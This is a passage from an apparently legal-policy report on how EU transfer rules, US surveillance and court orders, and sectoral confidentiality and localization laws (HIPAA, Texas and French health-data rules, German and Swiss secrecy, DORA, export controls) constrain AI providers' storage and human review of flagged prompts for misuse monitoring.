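The framework matters for AI monitoring because many of the largest providers, and their security teams, are American. To join, a US company publicly commits to a set of privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can punish it for breaking them. Duball (2026) reported in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that more than 3,700 organisations were taking part in November 2026. A provider that takes part can send European logs to its American analysts without SCCs or a transfer assessment.

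The Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, because American surveillance did not meet EU standards for privacy and redress, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). The United States responded in 2022 with an executive order requiring its intelligence agencies to collect only what is necessary and proportionate. It also created the Data Protection Review Court, to which Europeans can complain through their own regulators. The Commission adopted its third adequacy decision in 2023.

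Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Data Privacy Framework, and the court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. Latombe sits on the board of the French privacy regulator but sued in a personal capacity, as Allioui (2025) explains in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*. He argued that the Data Protection Review Court was not independent because it belongs to the executive branch. The judges replied that only the attorney general could dismiss its members, and only for cause, and that neither the attorney general nor the intelligence agencies could interfere in their work. Latombe also objected that agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval from an independent authority. The judges held that *Schrems II* requires court review after collection, which the Data Protection Review Court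 provides, not prior approval.

The judges assessed American law as it stood in 2023 and reminded the Commission to keep monitoring American law and to suspend or amend its decision if protection in the United States declines. Nash (2025) argued in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* that the framework remained "politically fragile" and vulnerable to changes in Washington. Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025, asking the Court of Justice to set the judgment aside and annul the framework (*Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). The court had not ruled by late November 2026.

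On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove an FTC commissioner without cause. The organisation noyb, which Schrems founded, says in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that EU treaty law requires independent oversight of data protection and that the Commission's decision refers to the FTC 259 times. It adds that the review court's independence rests on an executive order that the president can change at any time. The independence of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews surveillance programmes, is also in dispute. President Trump fired two of its members, and James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the courts to protect its independence.

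The EDPB asked the Commission in July to review the framework. Duball reports that EU and US officials replied at a conference in November that the FTC can still enforce companies' commitments, and that a Commission official said the Supreme Court's ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework rather than government access. Their reply is reasonable on whether enforcement works today, but weaker on the treaty's demand for independence, which concerns what a president could do to a commissioner who enforced the rules against a favoured company. Schrems was drafting a new challenge on that ground in August.

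If the framework fell, whether US-based monitoring could continue would depend largely on why. If the ruling only criticised the FTC, providers could switch to SCCs, which many probably have in their contracts already as a precaution. A ruling that criticised US surveillance law would be far more damaging, because a transfer assessment under SCCs has to consider the same law. When the Court of Justice struck down the previous framework in 2020, it gave companies no grace period.

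After the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, Meta relied on standard contractual clauses to transfer European data to the United States. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined it €1.2 billion because neither the clauses nor Meta's additional measures made up for the defects the court had found in US law. The regulator also ordered Meta to suspend the transfers within months, but the EU-US Data Privacy Framework took effect before the deadline and gave Meta another legal basis for them.

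An AI provider in the same position could keep running its classifiers in Europe, since checking prompts in Frankfurt doesn't require transferring them abroad, and it could hire reviewers in Ireland. The American team that compares European records with those from elsewhere would be the hardest to replace, because it needs readable text, which the EDPB found no technical way to protect.

### How regulators have enforced the transfer rules

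The Irish decision on TikTok is the closest precedent for letting reviewers abroad read European prompts. TikTok stored European users' data in Singapore and the United States, and staff in China could access it remotely. In May 2025 the Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million, with €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for failing to tell users about them properly. The case was the first transfer case about remote access rather than storage, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million* (2025).

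TikTok had SCCs in place and argued that Chinese law did not apply to data that its staff only viewed remotely. But its own legal assessment had found that parts of Chinese law, including rules on counter-espionage and national intelligence, fell short of EU standards. TikTok had to prove that remote viewing was safe, and the regulator held that it had failed to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" equivalent protection. The ruling did not prohibit all viewing of European data from China. TikTok also had to correct its evidence after discovering that it had stored some European data in China, contrary to what it had repeatedly told the inquiry.

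The smaller fine is also relevant to AI providers. TikTok did not name China in its 2021 privacy policy or explain that staff there could view data stored elsewhere. A provider that promises "storage in Europe" without mentioning reviewers in other countries risks the same finding.

In August 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €290 million for sending European drivers' data to its American headquarters for more than two years without a valid transfer tool. The data included location records, identity documents and in some cases criminal and medical information. Uber had removed standard contractual clauses (SCCs) from its agreements in 2021. It had some reason to think they no longer applied, because the Commission wrote the current clauses for recipients that are not themselves subject to the GDPR, and Uber's American company was subject to it. The regulator found that Uber still needed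 a transfer tool and that the exceptions in Article 49 could not cover routine transfers. The infringement ended in November 2023, when Uber began relying on the Data Privacy Framework. Uber said it would contest the fine.

European action against DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, concerned prompts. In January 2025 the Italian regulator ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner found that DeepSeek was unlawfully sending users' chats and uploaded files to processors in China. DeepSeek had no office in the EU, so the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content and left them to decide whether to remove it from their German stores. Neither regulator imposed a fine in those actions. A regulator has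 few ways to punish a company with no European presence, but it can put pressure on the company's distributors.

None of these cases was about misuse monitoring. No regulator has tested whether a security purpose would justify leniency, and nothing in Article 46 suggests that it would. Giving an analyst in another country access to look for fraud exposes the data to the same foreign laws as giving an engineer there access to fix a bug.

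Enforcement is slow. Ireland's regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies have paid barely €20 million of it because a court must confirm a fine before it becomes payable, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). In June 2026 Ireland's High Court upheld TikTok's liability and the fine but told the regulator to reconsider its order suspending data transfers to China, according to Stanciuc's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* (2026). The court objected to the suspension on procedural grounds, The News International reported in *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (2026). A suspension order threatens a provider planning a global review team more than a fine does, because the provider can spread the cost of a fine over years but cannot run the team without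 access to the records.

### Orders from foreign courts and agencies

A foreign government can also compel a transfer. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud companies that receive a valid warrant or other order to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control," wherever they store it. An American judge can therefore order an American provider to disclose a log stored in Frankfurt. The order may also cover a European subsidiary's records if the American parent company can obtain them. Microsoft France's legal director told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without France's agreement.

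A European processor's exposure to foreign demands for data is not in itself a transfer. The EDPB's guidelines on transfers give the example of a processor that belongs to a foreign group but handles data only in Europe. No transfer occurs until the processor complies with a foreign demand, but its customer should consider that risk before hiring it. If the processor discloses data against the customer's instructions, it becomes a controller for that disclosure and is responsible for it.

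Article 48 of the GDPR allows European authorities to recognise or enforce a foreign court's order for personal data only if the order is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Without such an agreement, a company may still disclose the data if it has another ground under the transfer rules. Under the EDPB's guidelines on Article 48, finalised in 2025, the company needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and a separate ground for the transfer. An American warrant alone provides neither. A provider may therefore have to choose between contempt of court in the United States and a GDPR fine in Europe, unless the request goes through a treaty, one of the GDPR's exceptions applies, or an American court narrows the order.

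Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) created a different risk by letting US intelligence agencies direct American communications and cloud companies to hand over the messages of foreigners believed to be abroad, without a court order for each person. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). A company that hosts AI chats probably counts as a provider under the law's definition, which Congress widened in 2024. An agency needs a foreign intelligence purpose to select a target, so an ordinary chatbot customer is unlikely to be one. But *Schrems II* concerned what powers a government has as much as how often it uses them.

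Congress let section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but this has had little immediate effect because the surveillance court reportedly approved another year of collection in March. Existing directives to companies remain enforceable until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, gives the end date as 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the agencies will generally need an individual order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

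A permanent lapse of section 702 would strengthen European companies' transfer assessments, since the law was one reason the Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield in 2020. The lapse might be temporary, because the administration has asked Congress to restore the law. Two senior Republican senators also suggested in June that the government draft an executive order to fill any gap, but the court objected in 2020 to surveillance under an executive order too. Civil liberties groups want a warrant requirement, but it would protect only Americans' data, not a German user's.

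Private litigants can also interfere with a provider's deletion periods. The New York Times and others sued OpenAI over copyright, and in May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete. The order expressly included conversations that users had deleted and those that privacy laws might require OpenAI to erase, and it made no exception for Europeans. OpenAI challenged the order but told users who asked about the GDPR that it was complying because it had to follow the law.

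OpenAI said that the order did not affect API customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because it had no logs of theirs to preserve. The judge clarified that the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise either. It did affect ordinary API customers, whose logs OpenAI normally deleted after 30 days. The general duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep much of the data it had already saved. The court later ordered it to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

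The order exposed a gap in the GDPR's protection of European users. American law cannot serve as a "legal obligation" under Article 6, so OpenAI needed another basis for keeping data past its own deletion date, such as a legitimate interest in defending itself in court. Article 48 offered little protection because much of the data was already in the United States and the order required OpenAI to keep it, not to send it. A court can therefore make a provider keep 30-day logs for longer. A provider that never stored the prompts has nothing to preserve, so customers have a legal reason to want ZDR even if they trust the provider.

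### A prompt from Frankfurt

A single request from a machine-tool maker in Frankfurt illustrates how the rules apply. An employee pastes an angry customer's email, including the customer's name and telephone number, into an AI tool and asks for a polite reply. The request first goes to the company's gateway, software that controls all its AI traffic and that a German contractor runs in Frankfurt. The gateway sends the text to a model that an American provider's Irish subsidiary runs in Sweden, and it sends a copy to a screening service in Virginia. The service flags the email because it contains a threat, and a contractor in Manila reads it.

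The table assumes that each company has a legal basis for its part and considers only the transfer rules.

| Hop | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Company to gateway in Frankfurt | Permitted | The data stays in the EU |
| Gateway to model in Sweden | Permitted | No transfer, as long as nobody outside Europe has access; the American parent's exposure to US orders is a risk to assess |
| Gateway to screening service in Virginia | Conditional | The service must belong to the Data Privacy Framework, or sign SCCs that pass a transfer assessment |
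| Screening service to reviewer in Manila | Conditional | A further contract must carry the same protection to the Philippines; under SCCs, the German side must also have authorised the reviewer |
| The same review with only Article 49 to support it | Barred | The exceptions do not cover routine, repeated transfers |
| Screening service to a US court, with only the court's order to support it | Barred | Article 48 requires an international agreement or another ground for the transfer |

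The transfer to Manila is the one companies are most likely to overlook. The company in Frankfurt does not deal directly with the reviewer and may know only that it hired an American service that belongs to the framework. The framework makes that service responsible for contractors it passes data to, but the EDPB complained in 2023 that the framework's text did not clearly require the American company to check the next country's laws first. SCCs clearly require this check. If it showed that local authorities could demand the text without adequate limits, the fourth row would change to "barred", because the reviewer cannot review encrypted text.

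The German company could remove both conditional hops by choosing a screening service that runs in Dublin and employs its reviewers there. If the service had a US parent company, it would still be exposed to American orders. If the email was part of a campaign of threats against companies on several continents, the service's analysts in Virginia would need access to the Dublin records to see the full pattern, and that access would again be a transfer.

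## Confidentiality rules in health care, law, banking and government

Hospitals, law firms, banks and defence contractors have duties of secrecy on top of general privacy law, and a professional who breaches them can lose a licence or, in some cases, go to prison. These duties apply first to the AI provider's customer. Before a hospital puts a patient's notes into a prompt, it has to know whether it may show them to the provider and whether the provider may then search them for misuse. Most of the rules let an outsider see the material if the outsider also accepts a duty of secrecy. They are stricter when the outsider reads it for its own purposes, as a provider does when it monitors to protect itself and the public.

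### Health records under HIPAA

The main US law on medical privacy is HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. It protects information that a "covered entity", such as a hospital, doctor or insurer, holds about an identifiable person's health, care or medical bills. It also binds the covered entity's contractors, which it calls "business associates". HIPAA doesn't protect someone who types their own symptoms into a consumer chatbot, because the chatbot company isn't a covered entity or a contractor for one.

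An AI provider that handles patient data for a hospital must sign a business associate agreement. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, lists the required terms in its *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* (2013). The provider may use the data only as the contract permits or the law requires, and must report any other use to the hospital. A subcontractor that receives the data also becomes a business associate and must accept the same restrictions. If a hospital buys a note-taking app that runs on another company's model, and that company sends flagged prompts to an outside review firm, the hospital needs an agreement with the app maker, the app maker with the model company, and the model company with the review firm. *Healthcare AI Deployment* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, advises that a business associate agreement should explicitly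 permit these flows of data. A cloud company needs an agreement even if it stores encrypted records without the key, because it is still a business associate under HHS guidance quoted in Bricker's *OCR releases HIPAA guidance on cloud computing services*.

HIPAA therefore allows an outside inspector, but the agreement cannot authorise everything. If a hospital needs a patient's permission to disclose something, it needs the same permission to disclose it to a vendor, according to *AI Chatbots and HIPAA* by the law firm Holland & Hart. The firm has also identified two exceptions that allow business associates to use patient data for their own purposes.

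One exception covers the business associate's "proper management and administration". HHS has never defined the phrase, and its few comments suggest a narrow reading. HHS has ruled out data mining for purposes that the contract does not name, and Holland & Hart found no official support for using the data to develop products. Misuse monitoring falls between managing the service and developing products. A provider that checks whether somebody has stolen a hospital's API key is managing its own service in the ordinary sense of the words. Studying patient notes to train a better jailbreak detector looks much more like product development. A provider that wants to rely on this exception should name abuse monitoring in the agreement.

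The other exception, data aggregation, lets a business associate combine records from several covered entities, but only for analyses that relate to those entities' own health care operations. HHS had quality comparisons between hospitals in mind. HIPAA's definition of health care operations includes detecting fraud and abuse, so an AI provider could argue that it may compare several hospitals' logs to find stolen accounts. It would struggle to justify the same comparison to find someone who used those accounts to write malware against a power company. The exception also does not provide for combining hospital logs with those of customers outside health care, as centralized monitoring normally would.

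A provider does not need either exception if the agreement lets it de-identify the data, since HIPAA no longer applies to the result. One accepted method is to remove eighteen kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and account numbers, for the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The provider could therefore keep the account code of the doctor who sent the prompt, which it needs to link suspicious requests. De-identification is difficult in practice because software has to find every identifying detail in free text.

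HIPAA also limits how much of the data anyone may use. According to HHS, the contract must hold a business associate to the hospital's "minimum necessary" policies. HIPAA's definition of "use" includes examination and analysis, so an automated check is a use just as human reading is. Letting people read only what software flags still helps a provider meet this limit, as it does under the GDPR's minimisation principle. Under one of its settings, OpenAI keeps flagged material and lets staff read it, and it accepts patient data under that setting from customers who have signed its health care agreement. The parties can therefore agree to human review of such data.

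Recent rule changes have not settled how the minimum-necessary standard applies to monitoring. The head of the HHS office that enforces HIPAA said in April 2026 that its security rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology, and that the office was considering adjusting the minimum-necessary standard, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026). HHS published a revised Privacy Rule on 19 November, which takes effect on 19 January 2027. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* reports that the rule's stated aims are to coordinate patients' care and improve their access to their records. A separate proposal to tighten the security rules, including on encryption, has been delayed until July 2027 at the earliest, according to EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026).

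### Where health records may be kept

HIPAA does not restrict where health data is stored, though some states have stricter rules. HHS allows a hospital to use a cloud company with servers abroad if the two have an agreement and the hospital considers the extra risks, such as the difficulty of enforcing American privacy rules in another country.

The Florida Senate's *Florida Electronic Health Records Exchange Act* (2024) requires health care providers that use certified electronic record systems to keep all off-site patient information in the continental United States, its territories or Canada. Facilities that need a state licence must swear under penalty of perjury that they comply, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *A Reminder About Florida's Ban on Offshore Health Data Storage* (2026). In the article's example, which resembles misuse review, a hospital may hire a firm to search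 its files for patients affected by a data breach. Such firms often charge much less if they do the work abroad.

Florida's statute regulates where providers store information and does not mention viewing it. A 30-day log of a Tampa hospital's prompts on a server in Ireland would break the rule. A classifier in Ireland that checks the prompts in memory arguably would not, because it stores nothing. It is less clear whether a contractor in Manila may open a log kept in Virginia. The text doesn't forbid it, but Workplace Privacy Report interprets the law as restricting access as well as storage, and few hospital executives would want to risk being wrong after signing a sworn statement.

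The Texas Legislature passed a similar law, *S.B. No. 1188*, in 2025. Since 1 January 2026, covered entities have had to keep electronic health records, including those created before that date, in the United States or its territories, which rules out storage in Canada. Texas also defines "covered entity" more broadly than HIPAA, to include many companies that store or analyse health information, so the requirement may apply directly to an AI provider. Penalties run up to $5,000 for a negligent violation, $25,000 for a knowing one and $250,000 for using patient data for financial gain.

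An earlier draft of Texas's health data storage law would have made Texans' records inaccessible to anyone outside the country, but the final version dropped this provision, according to Katten's *New Texas Law on Storage of Health Care Data*. The change suggests that lawmakers chose not to forbid remote viewing, although Hall Render's *New Texas Law on EHR Data Localization and AI* (2025) calls the law ambiguous on view-only access.

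The law's limit on who may see the records could matter more to an AI provider. A covered entity must make Texans' records accessible only to individuals who need them for job duties related to treatment, payment or health care operations. An analyst who looks for bioweapons requests on an AI provider's misuse team does not obviously have such duties. The clause seems not to restrict automated checks, because a classifier is not an "individual". But the law does not define "electronic health record", so a court would have to decide whether a prompt that quotes two lines of a patient's chart is one.

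France requires anyone who hosts health data on behalf of a hospital, doctor or patient to have a certificate from an accredited auditor, known as HDS from the French for "health data host". The current standard requires certified hosts to store the data in the European Economic Area, but it allows remote access from elsewhere if the access meets the GDPR's transfer rules and the host tells its customers. The hosting contract must also forbid the host from using the data for anything except the hosting service. An AI provider that keeps a French hospital's prompts for 30 days to look for misuse would therefore probably need a certificate, and would have to show that the monitoring is part of the service the hospital bought. A check that stores nothing is much less likely to count as hosting.

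### Lawyers, their clients and privilege

American lawyers work under two rules that people often confuse. Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential legal advice out of evidence. The professional duty of confidentiality is broader and covers nearly everything a lawyer learns while representing a client, whether or not a court could ask for it. Careless use of an AI tool can breach this duty and may also put privilege at risk.

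In July 2024, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 applied lawyers' duty of confidentiality to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, since each state writes its own rules. It tells lawyers to read a tool's terms to learn who can see what they enter. If the tool learns from its inputs, one client's secrets might appear in an answer to someone else, so the lawyer must first get the client's informed consent. A standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. A provider that keeps a log to catch misuse but does not train on it avoids this risk, though the lawyer must still take reasonable care over who reads the log.

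The Illinois ARDC, which investigates misconduct by lawyers in that state, warns in its guidance that providers often keep abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days even when the model itself has a zero-retention setting, and that human moderators may read them. It advises that systems with these logs disabled are "generally more appropriate" for sensitive information, but this is only a recommendation, so a lawyer may still conclude that a logged system is safe enough for a particular task. The ARDC also notes that when a lawyer uses an app built on another company's model, the app's maker controls the retention setting. OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR) setting covers its abuse logs too, so lawyers have to check whether each provider's zero-retention setting includes these logs.

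In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal case in New York, Rakoff (2026) held that privilege did not prevent prosecutors from reading a defendant's chats with Claude. Bradley Heppner, an executive under investigation for fraud, had used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence and later gave them to his lawyers. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording the chats. Privilege protects communications between client and lawyer, and Claude is not a lawyer. The chats were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Finally, Heppner had used Claude on his own initiative. The judge added that if his lawyers had told him to use it, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent, as an accountant who helps a lawyer sometimes does.

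Part of the ruling's reasoning could apply to misuse monitoring, although the ruling does not discuss it. Rakoff quoted another judge's view that users have no substantial privacy interest in chats which an AI platform "retains in the normal course of its business". Chats kept in a 30-day abuse log fit that description. Taken literally, the remark would mean that customers could lose privilege because of their provider's security practices.

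There are good reasons not to read the decision so broadly. Email companies scan messages too, and the American Bar Association concluded in 1999 that lawyers could still expect privacy in ordinary email. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) argues that commentators overstated the decision when they claimed that using AI automatically waives privilege. A business contract that forbids training and limits disclosure would remove most of the facts that supported the finding on confidentiality, and AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* suggests that courts may treat tools under such contracts differently. It also lists a contrasting decision, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which protected material that a litigant had prepared with AI. That case concerned the work-product doctrine, which protects preparation for a lawsuit. A party normally loses this protection only by showing the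 material to an opponent or making it easy for one to obtain, and a provider's reviewer is not an opponent. Heppner also lost on work product, but he lost because his lawyers had not asked for the reports and the reports did not reflect their strategy.

### Professional secrecy in Germany

Under section 203 of the German Criminal Code, a doctor, lawyer, tax adviser or member of certain other professions who reveals a client's secret without authority faces up to a year in prison or a fine. Until 2017 this made outsourcing risky, because a technician who could read the files counted as an outsider. Parliament then allowed professionals to reveal secrets to people who assist in their work, but only as much as those people need to provide their services.

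In return, the service provider's staff became criminally liable themselves. If one of them reveals a secret and the professional had failed to bind the provider to secrecy, the professional also commits an offence. A separate statute sets further conditions for lawyers. They must choose the provider carefully and sign a contract that explains the criminal penalties and settles whether the provider may use subcontractors. They may use a provider abroad if secrets have comparable protection there, or if the particular secrets don't need it. They need the client's consent for a service that directly concerns a single case, as translating one client's contract might, but not for a general tool used by the whole firm.

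German law can therefore permit an outside inspector if the inspection is needed for the service. But a law firm that wants AI to summarise documents does not need its provider to search them for cyberattacks. The firm would have to argue that providers don't offer strong models without monitoring, so it must accept monitoring to get the service. This argument weakens each time a provider offers a version without human review.

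Automated checks are easier to justify, because revealing a secret means revealing it to a person. A firm can reasonably argue that it has revealed nothing to the provider's staff if software scans its prompts and nobody at the provider can open them. If reviewers can open flagged prompts whenever they like, the firm has to rely on the 2017 exception, and the contract has to bind those reviewers too.

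### Banks

Breaching bank secrecy is also a crime in Switzerland. Under Article 47 of the Banking Act, bank employees and agents who intentionally disclose a client's secrets face up to three years in prison. A client can waive this protection. The Swiss regulator lets banks outsource work, including to other countries, if both the bank and the regulator can still audit it.

Location matters in Switzerland partly because Swiss criminal law may not apply to the person who reads the data. In 2018 Switzerland's highest court held that Rudolf Elmer, who had leaked client records, had not broken bank secrecy because he worked for the bank's Cayman Islands subsidiary, not the Swiss bank. A reviewer in Manila who works for an AI company's contractor could fall outside the law for similar reasons. The bank would then have to rely on its contracts to stop the reviewer from disclosing the data, and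 its own managers would remain liable in Switzerland for letting the data out. Many banks respond by removing or encrypting anything that identifies a client before it leaves the country. An AI provider can still check the remaining text for malware, but it can't tell which of the bank's clients a suspected fraud involves.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires their contracts for technology services to name the countries or regions where the provider performs the service and where it processes and stores the data. The provider must give notice before changing these locations. DORA does not require them to be in Europe, so a bank could agree to storage in Frankfurt and review in Manila, but the contract would have to name both. For important functions, the contract must also let the bank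 and its regulators inspect the provider. Inspectors will probably ask about the misuse team, so a provider needs to know who its reviewers are and where they work.

American banking law puts fewer limits on sharing data with service providers. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 lets a bank share customers' information with companies that work for it, and with others to prevent fraud, as long as the recipient does not use it for anything else. Reports by government bank examiners are subject to stricter rules, and contractors can generally see them only if they need them for their work and promise to keep them secret.

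### Export-controlled data and government work

For a defence contractor, a reviewer's nationality can matter as much as a server's location. The State Department's ITAR rules restrict technical information about military items, and the Commerce Department's EAR rules restrict technical information about goods with both civilian and military uses. If an engineer in Arizona asks a model to check the design of a missile fin, sending the design to a server in Ireland would be an export. Letting a Canadian reviewer read it in Seattle would also be an export, because the rules count showing technical data to a foreign person as an export even inside the United States. US citizens, permanent residents and certain refugees are not foreign persons under these rules. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

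Both sets of rules contain an exemption for encrypted data. Sending or storing unclassified technical data abroad does not count as an export if the data stays encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient, nobody else has the means to decrypt it, the encryption meets a set standard, and the company does not deliberately send the data to certain countries, such as Russia or China. A contractor can therefore keep encrypted drawings with a cloud company in Ireland that does not hold the key.

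The exemption no longer applies if the cloud company gets the key to scan the drawings for misuse, because a third party can then decrypt them. Storing them in Ireland becomes an export, even if the scan is automatic and lasts a fraction of a second. A hosted model has the same problem even without monitoring, because it can't answer without readable text. In practice, the contractor has to use a service whose servers are in the United States, where it does not need the exemption.

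Inside the United States, export rules treat automated and human review differently. The State Department said in 2016 that a foreign person's theoretical access to technical data does not count as a release. A classifier on a server in Virginia can therefore check a prompt containing a missile design without exporting anything, even if the company employs foreign engineers. If one of those engineers opens the flagged prompt, that is an export and normally needs a licence. A provider can still have people review such prompts if it limits the work to US persons or obtains government approval. Much of what the Commerce Department controls can also go to close allies without a licence.

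Government agencies add their own contract terms. The US Defense Department's standard clause for cloud services requires contractors to keep the department's data in the United States or its outlying areas unless a contracting officer approves another location. The clause also forbids contractors to access or use the data unless the contract specifically authorises it. A provider that wants to monitor a military customer's prompts therefore needs the customer's written agreement. Access to classified information also requires a security clearance and a need to know, requirements that an ordinary misuse reviewer cannot meet.

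### What the law forbids and what firms prefer to avoid

Few of these laws mention automated review. The distinction between software and people comes from the verbs they use, such as "reveal", "release" or "access", and from who must receive or access the information for the law to apply.

| Rule | Automated check | Human review by the provider | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Allowed under an agreement | Allowed under an agreement, kept to the minimum necessary | No fixed limit |
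| Texas health records law | Apparently unrestricted | Doubtful, unless the reviewer's job relates to health care operations | Storage in the US |
| French health data hosting | Easier if it stores nothing | Must be part of the hosting service | Storage in the European Economic Area |
| US lawyers' confidentiality | Reasonable care | Reasonable care, sometimes client consent | No fixed limit |
| German section 203 | Arguably reveals nothing if nobody can read the text | Only if needed for the service and bound to secrecy | Comparable protection abroad |
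| Swiss bank secrecy | Easier if no identifiable client data leaves the bank | Needs a secrecy contract, and in some cases a client's waiver | Allowed abroad on conditions |
| DORA | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Any, but the contract must name it |
| US export controls | Allowed on US servers | US persons, unless a licence or exception applies | Readable data abroad is an export |

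Only the Texas law and the export rules come close to barring ordinary human reviewers without also restricting software, and the export rules still allow reviewers who have the right nationality or a licence. Under HIPAA and DORA, whether a person may review the material depends mainly on what the customer and the provider sign. The law is a greater obstacle, especially in health care and in Germany, when a provider wants to use the material for its own purposes and compare it with other customers' records.

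Firms often refuse arrangements that the law allows. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes how eight members of a group that includes the security chiefs of large American banks worked with Anthropic on who should hold the data and the keys, and when a human may look at the data. Customers in regulated industries accepted the need for review but objected to having Anthropic's employees do it, since their own staff already had the training and clearance to see privileged or confidential material. Accepting Anthropic's 30-day log would have required them to notify their own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage, all of which is burdensome but legal.

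This caution is understandable because a hospital, a bank or a law firm usually answers to the patient or client for a leak, even when the provider's reviewer caused it. Large banks can negotiate the terms under which anyone reads their prompts, as these banks did. A two-lawyer practice in Illinois has the same duty of confidentiality but often has to accept whatever retention setting its software vendor chose.

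## Data localization laws outside the European Union

Many governments require companies to store certain data inside the country. How much such a law obstructs centralized monitoring depends mainly on whether it also lets companies send the data abroad, and on what terms.

### Three types of localization law

*The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures* (Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez, 2023), a study for the OECD, sorts explicit storage requirements by what they allow beyond local storage. A local-copy law lets the company keep another copy abroad, as British company law does for accounting records. The provider may have to pay for a second server, but such a law doesn't obstruct monitoring, because analysts can work from the copy abroad.

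A conditional law lets data leave if the sender meets certain conditions or gets approval. The GDPR's transfer rules have a similar effect without requiring local storage. Once a foreign provider has met the conditions, it can inspect prompts centrally. It usually has to meet them even for a classifier that stores nothing, because the prompt still crosses the border. Australia's law on its national health records system requires the records to stay in Australia but lets the system's operator process information abroad if it contains nothing personal or identifying. A similar rule for prompts would suit monitoring, because a provider that could not send the text overseas could probably still send a safety signal, such as a category and a severity score.

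A closed law requires data to be stored and processed inside the country and bans its export, apart from narrow exceptions or case-by-case permission. The provider can still run classifiers and employ reviewers there, but its central team cannot read the text. The United Arab Emirates has a law of this kind for health data. Abu Dhabi's health security standard also restricts such exports, according to *The Global Battle for Data Control* (Geist, 2026), a summary of the US government's latest annual report on trade barriers.

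Some laws also regulate where staff are located. New Brunswick, in Canada, requires public bodies to ensure that people access personal health information only from within Canada, with exceptions such as when the patient consents. South Korea's security certification for government cloud services requires operations staff to be based in Korea.

| Law | Type | Can a foreign provider inspect centrally? |
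|---|---|---|
| China, personal and "important" data | Conditional | Only with government approval for large volumes |
| Russia, citizens' personal data | Local database first, then conditional export | Doubtful since July 2025 |
| India, most personal data | Conditional, with few conditions so far | Yes |
| India, payment data | Closed for storage | A brief check abroad, but not a log |
| Vietnam, personal data | Conditional, with some local copies | Yes, with an assessment filed within 60 days of the first transfer |
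| Saudi Arabia, personal data | Conditional | Yes, with safeguards |
| United Arab Emirates, health data | Closed, with exceptions | Usually not |

### How many of these laws exist

The most recent systematic count comes from Ferracane, González Ugarte and Rogaler (2025), in *Global Trends in Digital Trade Policies and Practices*. Their database covers the rules of 146 countries as of 2023. It includes 106 measures that ban data exports or require local processing, 44 requirements to store a local copy, 18 requirements to use or build data centres or servers in the country, and 141 conditional regimes, many of them similar to the GDPR. Only 15 countries did not regulate data transfers. China had the most restrictions, with 18, followed by Indonesia with 11, Saudi Arabia with nine and India with eight.

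Other counts differ because they use other definitions of a measure. Del Giovane and colleagues included only explicit requirements to store or process data locally, and found 96 in 40 countries by early 2023. More than two-thirds of these also prohibited export. The think tank ITIF (2021) counted 144 restrictions in 62 countries, up from 67 in 35 countries four years earlier. Prompts that contain no personal data can also fall under such rules. A separate OECD study, *A Preliminary Mapping of Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Flow of Non-Personal Data* (López González, Del Giovane and Ferencz, 2025), identified 124 measures affecting such data.

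The US trade report is newer but less systematic. The 2026 edition lists 34 jurisdictions that regulate cross-border data flows, up from 27 in 2025, according to Public Citizen, an advocacy group that objects to calling privacy laws trade barriers. The report collects what the US government regards as obstacles for American companies, so it includes Norway and Switzerland for their ordinary privacy rules.

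These totals are a poor guide to the effect on monitoring because a rule about accounting records and a rule covering every payment in India each count as one measure.

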